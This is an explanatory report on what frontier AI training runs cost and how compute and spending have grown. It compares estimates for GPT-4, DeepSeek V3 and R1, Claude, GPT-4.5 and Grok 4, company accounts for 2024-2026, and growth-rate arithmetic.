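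Google pays less for its chips than a customer would, so $30 million is a reasonable guess at what the run cost Google. The rental figure is better for comparing how much computing each model needed. Stanford HAI puts Gemini Ultra's training compute at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also about 2.4 times GPT-4's.

### Adding experiments and staff

These figures cover only a single successful training run. OpenAI also paid for experiments, failed attempts, testing, fine-tuning and staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated this wider development cost for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

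For compute, they multiplied the final run by a factor of between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for that range is thin:

- OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 took 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 14% as much as the main run. This leaves out failures and other experiments, so the true factor must be higher than 1.14.
- The OPT-175B team put its total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
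- About 63% of the compute for BLOOM went to smaller models, which implies a factor of 2.7.
- One estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure had one unit of experimentation for every two of training, though "training" there included some retraining.

With this adjustment, the hardware cost for the whole development of GPT-4 is about $90 million. None of the evidence for the adjustment comes from GPT-4 itself. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply that all research compute was about ten times the compute used for final runs, well above the range's upper limit of 4. Their figures include research for models that OpenAI had not yet released, so they aren't a direct test of the range, but they suggest that the factor may exceed 4 for later models.

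Cottier and colleagues based their staff estimate on the number of contributors named in each model's paper: 25 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. For GPT-4, they assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the model, with a range of 5% to 80%. They put the median cost of a full-time employee at $330,000 a year, including equity. At those medians, GPT-4 had the equivalent of 57 full-time staff, costing about $19 million for each year of the project. Equity is the hardest part to value, with a range of $35,000 to $490,000 a year per person, so they also calculated cost shares without it.

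| Share of development cost, across the four models | With equity | Without equity |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, at 49%, partly because its hardware was cheap for Google. Its long contributor list may also inflate the figure, even though Cottier and colleagues assumed that 428 of the contributors each spent only about 1% of their time on the model.

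If $90 million of hardware was 47–64% of the total, GPT-4 cost roughly $140–190 million to develop. This is consistent with Altman's figure of "more than" $100 million. The most natural reading is that he meant development cost, since a chief executive asked what a model cost would probably not count only three months' depreciation on the servers.

Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out data-centre buildings and the cost of acquiring training data. It also excludes operations staff, maintenance and interest on any loans used to buy the hardware. Data probably added little to the cost of GPT-4. Yafah Edelman, whose *Report on Frontier Model Training* (2023) is the source of the $500 million figure, guesses that preparing the data took hundreds of thousands of hours of cheap labour, for under $1 million in total. Edelman also found no substantial evidence that OpenAI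 had paid to license data before training GPT-4; its deal with the Associated Press came later.

### Should the whole cluster count?

Edelman defines the cost of a frontier model as what a company must spend to create it. That means the full price of the hardware, plus salaries, electricity and other running costs while the company designs and trains the model.

The main evidence is a leak of OpenAI's projected expenses for 2022, the year it trained GPT-4, which included $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for unspecified items. Edelman dropped the unspecified items, leaving about $506 million, and estimated that a frontier model's cost is roughly 80% hardware, 18% staff and 2% power. As a check, Edelman also estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $500 million, which fits 25,000 chips at $15,000 each if chips make up 70% of a cluster's cost.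 Cottier and colleagues' estimate is $800 million, and most of the difference arises because their multipliers imply that chips make up only 49% of the cost.

The match between OpenAI's spending and the price of the hardware is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI rented its computing from Microsoft. The $416 million was probably mostly a year's rent for everything OpenAI did, not the price of a cluster. At $1 to $1.37 per A100 per hour, renting 25,000 A100s for all of 2022 would have cost $220–300 million, so GPT-4's cluster could account for much of the $416 million, but not all of it.

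Edelman's argument against the rental figures is stronger. The low hourly prices behind them usually require a contract of several years, which is most of the hardware's useful life. Edelman compares such a contract to a mortgage, because the provider's hardware is worth little by the end. A three-year commitment to 25,000 A100s at $1.37 an hour each comes to $900 million, more than Cottier and colleagues' estimate for buying the cluster. A developer with only $78 million could not have trained GPT-4 at that price.

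Edelman also doubts that anyone can calculate depreciation reliably in such a fast-moving market. The resale value of AI chips depends on whether AI models turn out to be profitable, which is what a developer is betting on. Demand for AI may have pushed the value of an A100 above what OpenAI's supplier paid for it.

A reader of Edelman's report objected that the hardware has other uses. If a company keeps its chips for 18 months and spends six on testing, three on the training run and nine on serving customers, only half the price of the chips belongs to the model's development. By that reasoning, $375 million of chips would add about $188 million to the cost of development. Edelman replied that this was probably the choice in the report that inspired the least confidence.

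Another reader, who had managed cloud budgets of several million dollars, thought the true cost was always well above simple depreciation. A company can't keep its chips doing useful work every hour. It may have to repeat part of a run, and customers won't use all the spare chips the day after training ends. Selling the chips is risky because the company may not be able to buy new ones when it next needs them.

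Amortising is the better way to estimate the cost of one model. If OpenAI trained three models on the same cluster, Edelman's definition would count the hardware three times, and the total would exceed what anyone had paid. The second reader's point still matters, because some idle time is unavoidable when running a cluster, and the $40 million includes none of it. Edelman's approach is better suited to estimating how much money a company must be able to raise or commit before it can train a model.

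### Which figure to use

| Question | Best available answer |
|---|---|
| How much hardware value and electricity did the final run use up? | About $40 million |
| What were its chip-hours worth at long-contract rental prices? | $63–78 million |
| What did it cost to develop GPT-4, including experiments and staff? | More than $100 million, probably $140–190 million |
| How much did OpenAI expect to spend on computing, data and staff in 2022? | About $500 million |
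| How much would it have cost to buy the cluster? | $500–800 million |

The development cost is closest to what most people mean when they ask what GPT-4 cost. It is also the least certain of these estimates, because it depends on guesses about experiments and staff as well as an uncertain number of chip-hours.

When comparing training costs over time, using a consistent method matters more than which figure is chosen. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's amortised estimates and reports that by July 2026 the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, which means an increase from $40 million to about $400 million. Applying the same tenfold increase to Altman's figure would give more than $1 billion, over twice the amortised estimate for the same run.

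## Why do figures for newer models run from millions to billions of dollars?

Published figures for GPT-4 differ twentyfold, but those for newer models differ far more. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gives $294,000 for its reasoning model R1, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. The second figure is roughly 17,000 times the first, mostly because it covers a year of a whole company's research, while DeepSeek's covers one stage of one model's training. Final training runs alone range from about $6 million to $500 million, mostly because some used far more chips for far longer.

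### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek released V3, the model it built R1 on, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip-hours for each stage of training and prices them at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
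| Further training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This is the cloud-price cost of a final run. DeepSeek stated that it leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to see how much it matters.)

The chip-hours are believable. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so counting operations gives

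6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip over the pre-training hours, a little less than the 400 trillion Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can check its parameter count, but outsiders can't check the number of tokens, as Dario Amodei points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from a week after R1 came out.

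Meta's run took 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's, and at $2 an hour it would have cost $62 million. It also took about 11 times as many operations, so the two companies got roughly the same number of operations out of each chip-hour. V3 was cheaper mainly because each token passed through 37 billion parameters instead of 405 billion.

The table leaves out some of the work behind V3. DeepSeek had already tested two of V3's main design features in DeepSeek-V2. It also taught V3 to reason by training it on the output of a model from the R1 series. The 5,000 chip-hours of post-training are far too few to include building that model.

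### The $294,000 for R1

The R1 figure covers even less. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an earlier version, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Creating example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 per chip-hour.

All of this was post-training on an existing base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, so the reasoning stage increased the cost by only about 5%. These figures leave out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments, which used a smaller model and older A100 chips.

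### What the critics added

Data Center Dynamics objected that DeepSeek didn't rent its servers and that the $5.6 million figure covers only one of its training runs. The first objection makes little difference, because a year's rent for one chip at $2 an hour is about $17,500, close to what the chip itself probably cost. DeepSeek's price per hour is therefore not suspiciously low.

The other objection matters more. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that estimates for V3 run from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. The lower end is easy to reach. Cottier and colleagues' multiplier of 1.2 to 4 for experiments and failures would give $7–22 million for V3, and OpenAI's 2024 ratio of about ten would give $56 million. Reaching several hundred million would require counting the cost of staff, several years of earlier research or the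 purchase of hardware that DeepSeek also used for other things.

Amodei cited reports, which he said he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper chips (a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s), and he put their cost at around $1 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number. Amodei wrote that American companies also own or rent far more chips than they use for their best-known models. They use the others to develop ideas, and sometimes to train larger models that are not ready or that need more than one attempt.

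Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, because the $6 million paid for one training run and the billions paid for running whole companies. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But his distinction between the two figures is sound, and DeepSeek's own list of the costs its figure excludes supports it.

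### Claude's few tens of millions

Amodei offered a fairer comparison from his own company, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20–50 million, it is four to nine times DeepSeek's figure for V3. He gave no breakdown, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the amount includes post-training or failed attempts.

He also thought a gap of about this size was normal. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, and he considered V3 weaker by an amount equivalent to about a factor of two in cost. On those assumptions, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. This argument depends heavily on the fourfold guess, which he did not derive in the essay.

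The figure for Sonnet fits the outside evidence on compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $50 million at 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour. That is as close a match as can be expected from an estimate based on test scores.

The same conversion gives $70–280 million for the larger Claude Opus 4, using Epoch AI's compute range. But that range is speculative, and the price is for H100s, which are only one of several types of chip that Anthropic uses.

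### GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

The most expensive runs with detailed public estimates cost several hundred million dollars each. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's run by combining its estimates of the cluster and the length of the run with a range of hardware rental prices.

| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of run | 90 days | 165 days |
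| Rent per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

Taking the geometric mean of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The run would cost $130 million if all three inputs were at the low end and $1.2 billion if all three were at the high end. Neither is likely, since all three errors would have to push the cost in the same direction. If the inputs vary independently, the true cost has an 80% chance of falling between roughly $200 million and $750 million.

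Grok 4 is a 2025 model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Epoch calculated the cost in two ways. The first multiplies the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. The second adds the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of electricity. Epoch puts electricity use at 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost between $25 million and $62 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

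Both methods give $490 million, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both start from the same figure of 246 million chip-hours. Epoch AI got that figure from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. If xAI scaled up half as much as Epoch AI assumed, both cost estimates are too high by similar amounts.

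The range of rental prices is also narrow. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, the same chip-hours would cost $370 million to $740 million. Both runs probably cost in the middle hundreds of millions of dollars, and it seems that nobody outside the two companies knows which cost more.

### Where the rest of OpenAI's research compute went

GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of what OpenAI spent on final training runs around 2024. The other models were much cheaper. The table converts Epoch AI's compute ranges into dollars, again assuming 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour.

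| Model | Epoch AI's compute range (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10^25 | $14–70 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 1–10 × 10^24 | $1.4–14 million |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 1–100 × 10^24 | $1.4–140 million |

Under Epoch AI's assumptions, reinforcement learning for an o-series reasoning model built on GPT-4o would add about $20 million at most. Denain and Wu's total of $500 million for all the final runs, a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion, is consistent with these figures.

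That $5 billion comes from reports in The Information and The New York Times based on documents OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took "multiple" to mean two, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. It combined the two categories because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research. The $5 billion excludes the $1.8 billion cost of serving the models to users.

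The figures in the investor documents for the last quarter of the year were projections, and the two-year assumption is a guess, but the main finding doesn't depend on either. Even if the research compute was only $1 billion, which reduces the total to $4 billion, and GPT-4.5 cost the full $1.2 billion, its final run would still be less than a third of the total.

The remainder went to small trial runs, rehearsals for the large run, failed attempts and models that OpenAI had not released by early 2025. Epoch AI matched the 2024 spending with models released between roughly the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. That period includes GPT-4.5, so its release in 2025 doesn't explain the gap.

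This also makes it hard to say what any one model cost to develop. An experiment in 2024 may have improved GPT-4.5, a separate reasoning model and a model released a year later, just as DeepSeek's work on V2 helped to produce V3. Dividing the $5 billion in proportion to the models' final training runs would put the cost of GPT-4.5 at nearly $4 billion, but a different rule would give a very different answer.

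### Company spending in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI compiled similar 2025 figures for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Anthropic's figures are less certain because they come from press reports based on the company's projections late in the year.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
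|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research and development compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | – | $48 million | $72 million |

None of these accounts separates final runs from experiments, so they can't show whether OpenAI's one-in-ten ratio is typical. Research compute was the largest expense at all three companies, at 42% to 59% of the total. In six months, Z.ai spent as much on research compute as 33 runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's would have cost. A Chinese developer can therefore have accounts that look like an American developer's on a smaller scale, even if its final run for a model costs only a few million dollars.

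The best full-year figure for OpenAI in 2025 is broader still. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, cites an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The statement shows total costs of $34 billion. OpenAI paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, but those payments cover serving ChatGPT's users as well as research, so they are a poor guide to the cost of training.

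The totals for 2026 are larger again. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), including $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). The $567 billion in Forlini's headline is the upper end of what Anthropic has promised to pay suppliers for compute and infrastructure, under contracts some of which last 20 years, but it too could easily be mistaken for a training cost.

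Anthropic's accounts also suggest that $2 an hour is no longer a safe assumption. The Chinese business site TMTPost, in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5 billion for short-term capacity priced well above its multi-year contracts. A developer that needs chips at short notice may now pay much more for the same training run than one that reserved them years ahead.

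### What did the leading models of 2026 cost?

The company totals don't show how much OpenAI spent on GPT-6 or GPT-6.2 Astra, or how much Anthropic spent on Claude Fable or Claude Mythos. They also leave out Google, which makes Gemini 4, and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.

Poleg's chart runs to July 2026, but its record of about $400 million is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model from a year earlier. The chart can only include models with a cost estimate in Epoch AI's database, so it would omit a more expensive 2026 run if nobody had estimated its cost. The $400 million figure is therefore best treated as a minimum for the record.

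Anthropic's spending gives a rough idea of how much higher the true figure might be. In 2025, about 60% of its compute spending went to research and development. If that share still held in the third quarter of 2026, and a tenth of research and development compute spending went to final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic would have spent around $600 million that quarter on final runs for all the models it was training. Both ratios may have changed, and the second comes from a different company, so this supports only a rough range of hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars a year.

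### The price of the clusters

Buying the hardware costs several times as much as using it for one run. Amodei's figure of $1 billion for 50,000 Hopper chips works out to $20,000 per chip. Going by the two breakdowns of GPT-4's hardware, chips make up 49% to 70% of a cluster's price, so a complete cluster costs roughly $29,000 to $41,000 per chip.

At that price, the 2,048 chips used to train DeepSeek-V3 would cost $60–80 million with their servers and network, more than ten times the $5.6 million for the training run. The 40,000 to 100,000 chips used to train GPT-4.5 would cost $1–4 billion. Microsoft paid for that hardware, since OpenAI owned very little in 2024.

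The cluster for Grok 4 is harder to price. In early 2025, Amodei described Colossus, the Memphis data centre where xAI trained the model, as two to three times the size of DeepSeek's reported stock of chips. That means 100,000 to 150,000 chips and a price of $3–6 billion, or more if xAI expanded the site before training began.

A site's price can also be estimated from its power supply. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. By Epoch AI's assumptions for Grok 4, an H100 with its share of networking and cooling draws about 1.7 kilowatts at peak, so 100,000 of them need 170 megawatts. At the same price per gigawatt, that site would cost $6.5 billion, about 50% more than the highest price above. The difference is unsurprising, because the $38 billion is a 2026 figure and covers the whole data centre, including the building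 and power equipment.

The GPT-4.5 cluster would be only 2–6% of the compute OpenAI now has. Epoch AI calculates, from the power capacity OpenAI has disclosed, that the company's total compute is equal to about 1.7 million H100s.

### The figures sorted by what they include

The table puts company-wide figures in the development column because a company's research spending covers many models. The acquisition costs, the 80% range for GPT-4.5 and the conversion for Claude Opus 4 are calculations from the inputs above, not published estimates. A dash means none of the sources above supports a figure.

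| Model or company | Final run | Development | Acquisition of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000, for post-training only | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | Tens of millions to several hundred million | $60–80 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A few tens of millions | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | $70–280 million | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | About $390 million (range $200–750 million) | Part of OpenAI's $5 billion | $1–4 billion |
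| Grok 4 | $490 million | – | $3–6 billion or more |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $500 million for all released models | $5 billion, compute only | Rented |
| Anthropic, 2025 | – | $4.1 billion, compute only | – |
| MiniMax, nine months of 2025 | – | $142 million, compute only | – |
| Z.ai, six months of 2025 | – | $183 million, compute only | – |

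## How fast have training compute and spending grown?

Training compute for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the cost of their final training runs has grown two- to threefold a year. Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI's database, and the rates depend on which models are included and when the measurement starts.

### Training compute

Epoch AI's 2024 review found that the training compute of frontier models grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 5.7. It counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, and estimated the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute over time.

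A single straight line fits those years badly, though. A line that bends around the start of 2018 fit better in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data, although the bend could fall anywhere from late 2016 to mid-2019. After the bend, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year (3.6 to 4.9). Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation.

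The recent growth rate of 4.2 leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including these two game-playing systems lowers the rate to 3.3, because their unusually large training runs near the start of the period make later growth look slower. If the fitted trend line is allowed to jump at the break as well as change slope, the rate rises to 4.8 without the two systems, or 4.4 with them.

Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* (2025) puts growth in frontier models' training compute at 4.8-fold a year since 2020. For AI models more broadly, Epoch AI now estimates 4.4-fold a year since 2010, up from 4.1-fold in the 2024 review. Both figures are within the 90% intervals of the earlier estimates, so they are weak evidence that growth has sped up.

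### How the choice of models changes the rate

Training compute for OpenAI's largest models has grown 5.3-fold a year. For the flagship GPT models alone, Epoch AI calculated a rate of 10.9-fold a year, which would produce a hundredfold increase in under two years. But that estimate is based on only five models, and its uncertainty interval runs from 4-fold to 63-fold a year.

The GPT series also began when language models were small compared with other AI systems. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, largely because they were catching up with those systems. They caught up around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 came out, and the compute used to train the largest language models has since grown about fivefold a year.

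Changing the size of the frontier group affects the growth rate much less. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 models and got rates between 5.2 and 5.4 for 2010 to 2024. Its older definition, which included models trained with well above the average compute of their time, would have given 3.7.

Estimates of growth over short periods are too imprecise to be of much use. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, the central estimate is 4.4-fold a year, but the interval of 1.5 to 11.8 is consistent with either a sharp slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

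Epoch AI also checked its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3. At fourfold growth a year, the largest model at GPT-4's release would have used 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and at fivefold, 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. This is a weak test, since GPT-4 was in the data that produced the rates. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have found 3.2-fold growth for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those rates give a range of about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, so a forecaster in 2020 could have predicted little more than its order of magnitude.

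### What secrecy does to the trend

The 2024 review used 333 compute estimates, so its trend leaves out models without one. If a company trains a record-sized model but never releases it, or discloses too little for anyone to estimate its compute, the measured trend will be too low at the recent end.

Secrecy can also hide a change in the trend. For its Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 figures, Epoch AI assumed some scale-up from an earlier model. If analysts base such assumptions on past growth, their estimates will tend to match the old rate even if actual growth has changed. This is more of a problem for models from 2025 onwards than for the 2024 review.

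Errors in individual estimates matter most in comparisons of just two models. GPT-4 used an estimated 67 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out 34 months later, a growth rate of 4.4-fold a year. If the GPT-4 estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.5-fold to 5.6-fold a year. A trend line fitted to dozens of models is much less sensitive to one bad estimate, unless most of the errors are in the same direction.

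### The cost of a training run

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Release date explains only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost. Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high but grow at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year.

Estimated growth in training cost rises to 3.0-fold a year (2.4 to 3.7) when Cottier and colleagues exclude the 19 of their 41 models that were trained on Google's TPUs. Part of the reason may be that their estimates of what a TPU costs Google stay between $5,000 and $5,500 for all four generations from 2015 to 2021, while NVIDIA's prices rose over roughly the same period. The higher rate is probably the better guide for companies that buy or rent NVIDIA's chips. Release date also explains more of the variation in cost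 among the remaining 22 models (77%) than in the full sample.

Grok 4 is outside the sample, so it can serve as a rough check on the measured trend. It came out about 28 months after GPT-4, and its estimated cost of $490 million is 12 times GPT-4's amortised cost and 6 times Stanford HAI's rental estimate for GPT-4. Those ratios imply cost growth of 2.9-fold a year, which is above the measured trend, and 2.2-fold a year, which is below it.

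The cost of buying the clusters has grown at a similar rate, 2.5-fold a year across 40 estimates. This is slightly surprising because longer runs use up more of a cluster's value, so the cost of a run should have risen faster than the price of the cluster. Cottier and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in which models each analysis includes.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

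Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer, using faster chips or getting closer to the chips' peak speed. Epoch AI measured the first three for frontier models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
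| Peak speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. The product of the three rates is 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly. Many models lack data on one or more of the factors, so each rate comes from a slightly different set of models. Among models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

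Utilisation has contributed little to compute growth. Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models, and they suggest a rise of about 1.1-fold a year, with an interval that includes no rise. If counted, that rise would account for about 7% of the growth.

A comparison of two models can easily give a misleading growth rate for the number of training chips. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares a Google model trained on 800 GPUs in 2016 with Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 16,384 in 2024, which implies growth of about 1.5-fold a year. Replacing Llama with GPT-4.5, which used an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 chips, gives 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also attributes the growth in training compute primarily to larger machines, which had more than 100,000 chips by 2025.

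In a second estimate, based on 38 large language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that the length of training runs grew 1.4-fold a year (1.3 to 1.5). Longer runs are the source of compute growth most likely to run out, because a run can't usefully go on for years while better chips and methods arrive.

Most of this growth came from higher spending. Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run, grew about 2.6-fold a year, close to the growth in cost. So the price of a chip-hour seems to have changed fairly slowly, while the computation done in each chip-hour grew 1.4-fold a year.

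The growth in compute can also be divided between higher spending and better price-performance. Epoch AI now estimates that price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year (1.25 to 1.47), slightly below the 1.4 that Cottier and colleagues used. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, spending must grow threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending then accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and better hardware for the rest.

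### How long tenfold and hundredfold increases take

For steady growth, the waiting time follows from logarithms:

years = log(total increase) ÷ log(growth per year)

If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 1 ÷ log₁₀(4.2), which is 1 ÷ 0.623, or 1.6 years. A hundredfold increase takes twice as long because it is two tenfold increases in a row. The ranges below use the 90% intervals.

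| Quantity | Growth per year | Years for tenfold | Years for hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute since 2018 | 4.2-fold | 1.6 (1.4–1.8) | 3.2 (2.9–3.6) |
| Frontier training compute since 2020 | 4.8-fold | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Amortised cost | 2.4-fold | 2.6 (2.2–3.3) | 5.3 (4.3–6.6) |
| Amortised cost without Google's chips | 3.0-fold | 2.1 (1.8–2.6) | 4.2 (3.5–5.3) |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.35-fold | 7.7 (6.0–10.3) | 15 (12–21) |

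These are averages, and individual models can be well above or below the trend. A tenfold increase in one year would be 2.4 times what the trend predicts, which is plausible for one unusually large run, and a hundredfold increase would be 24 times what it predicts.

A training run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 580,000 H100s running at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B. That is about two-thirds of the roughly 890,000 H100s that NVIDIA sold in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates.

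### Why ten times the compute costs about six times as much

If a developer bought ten times as much computation on the same day at the same prices, it would pay ten times as much. An on-trend increase takes 1.6 years, and by then each dollar buys more:

cost increase = 10 ÷ 1.4^1.6 ≈ 10 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 5.8

The newer price-performance figure of 1.35 gives a factor of 6.2, which is still about six. GPT-4's amortised cost was $40 million, so ten times the compute would cost roughly $230 million.

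The faster a developer scales up, the less it benefits from improvements in hardware. Training with ten times the compute after only one year would cost about seven times as much. Training with a hundred times the compute would cost about 34 times as much after 3.2 years and about 71 times as much after one year. For GPT-4, those hundredfold increases would bring the cost to about $1.4 billion and $2.9 billion, respectively.

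Hardware improves in steps, with each new generation of chips. The H100 had 3.2 times the peak speed of the A100, and Epoch AI prices it at $25,000, compared with about $15,000 for an A100 in 2020. A dollar spent on H100s therefore bought 1.9 times as much speed as a dollar spent on A100s a little over two years earlier, a gain of about 1.3-fold a year. A developer that scaled up its compute tenfold just before the H100 arrived would have missed nearly all of that gain and paid close to ten times as much.

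The measured cost trend of 2.4-fold a year implies a smaller increase, about fourfold in 1.6 years. Without Google's chips (TPUs), the trend implies a 5.8-fold increase, the same as the calculation above, so the low cost assigned to TPUs could explain most of the gap. Rising utilisation would also reduce the cost of each operation, as would the move to shorter number formats, which Cottier and colleagues left out of their price-performance trend. For a company that uses NVIDIA's chips, a sixfold increase is the safer planning figure.

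### How fast the supply of chips is growing

In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would rise tenfold in about 2.5 years and a hundredfold in about five.

Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The quarterly figures that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026 show the surge. In the last quarter of 2022, NVIDIA's and Google's chips added computing power equal to about 91,000 H100s. A year later, the quarterly figure was about 534,000, and nearly four-fifths of it came from H100s themselves. (The 2022 figure is slightly low because some of Google's chips are missing.)

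Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant evidence of this. NVIDIA had not recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by the end of its July quarter, so the data may show a lull between generations. Google's supply was still growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in a single quarter of 2026.

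The computing power of frontier training clusters has grown about as fast as the chip supply, so individual runs haven't taken up an ever-larger share of the world's chips. Cluster computing power rose about 2.4-fold a year, based on multiplying the growth in the number of chips by the growth in their speed. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Training compute has grown faster than the chip supply, and much of the extra growth came from running the clusters for longer.

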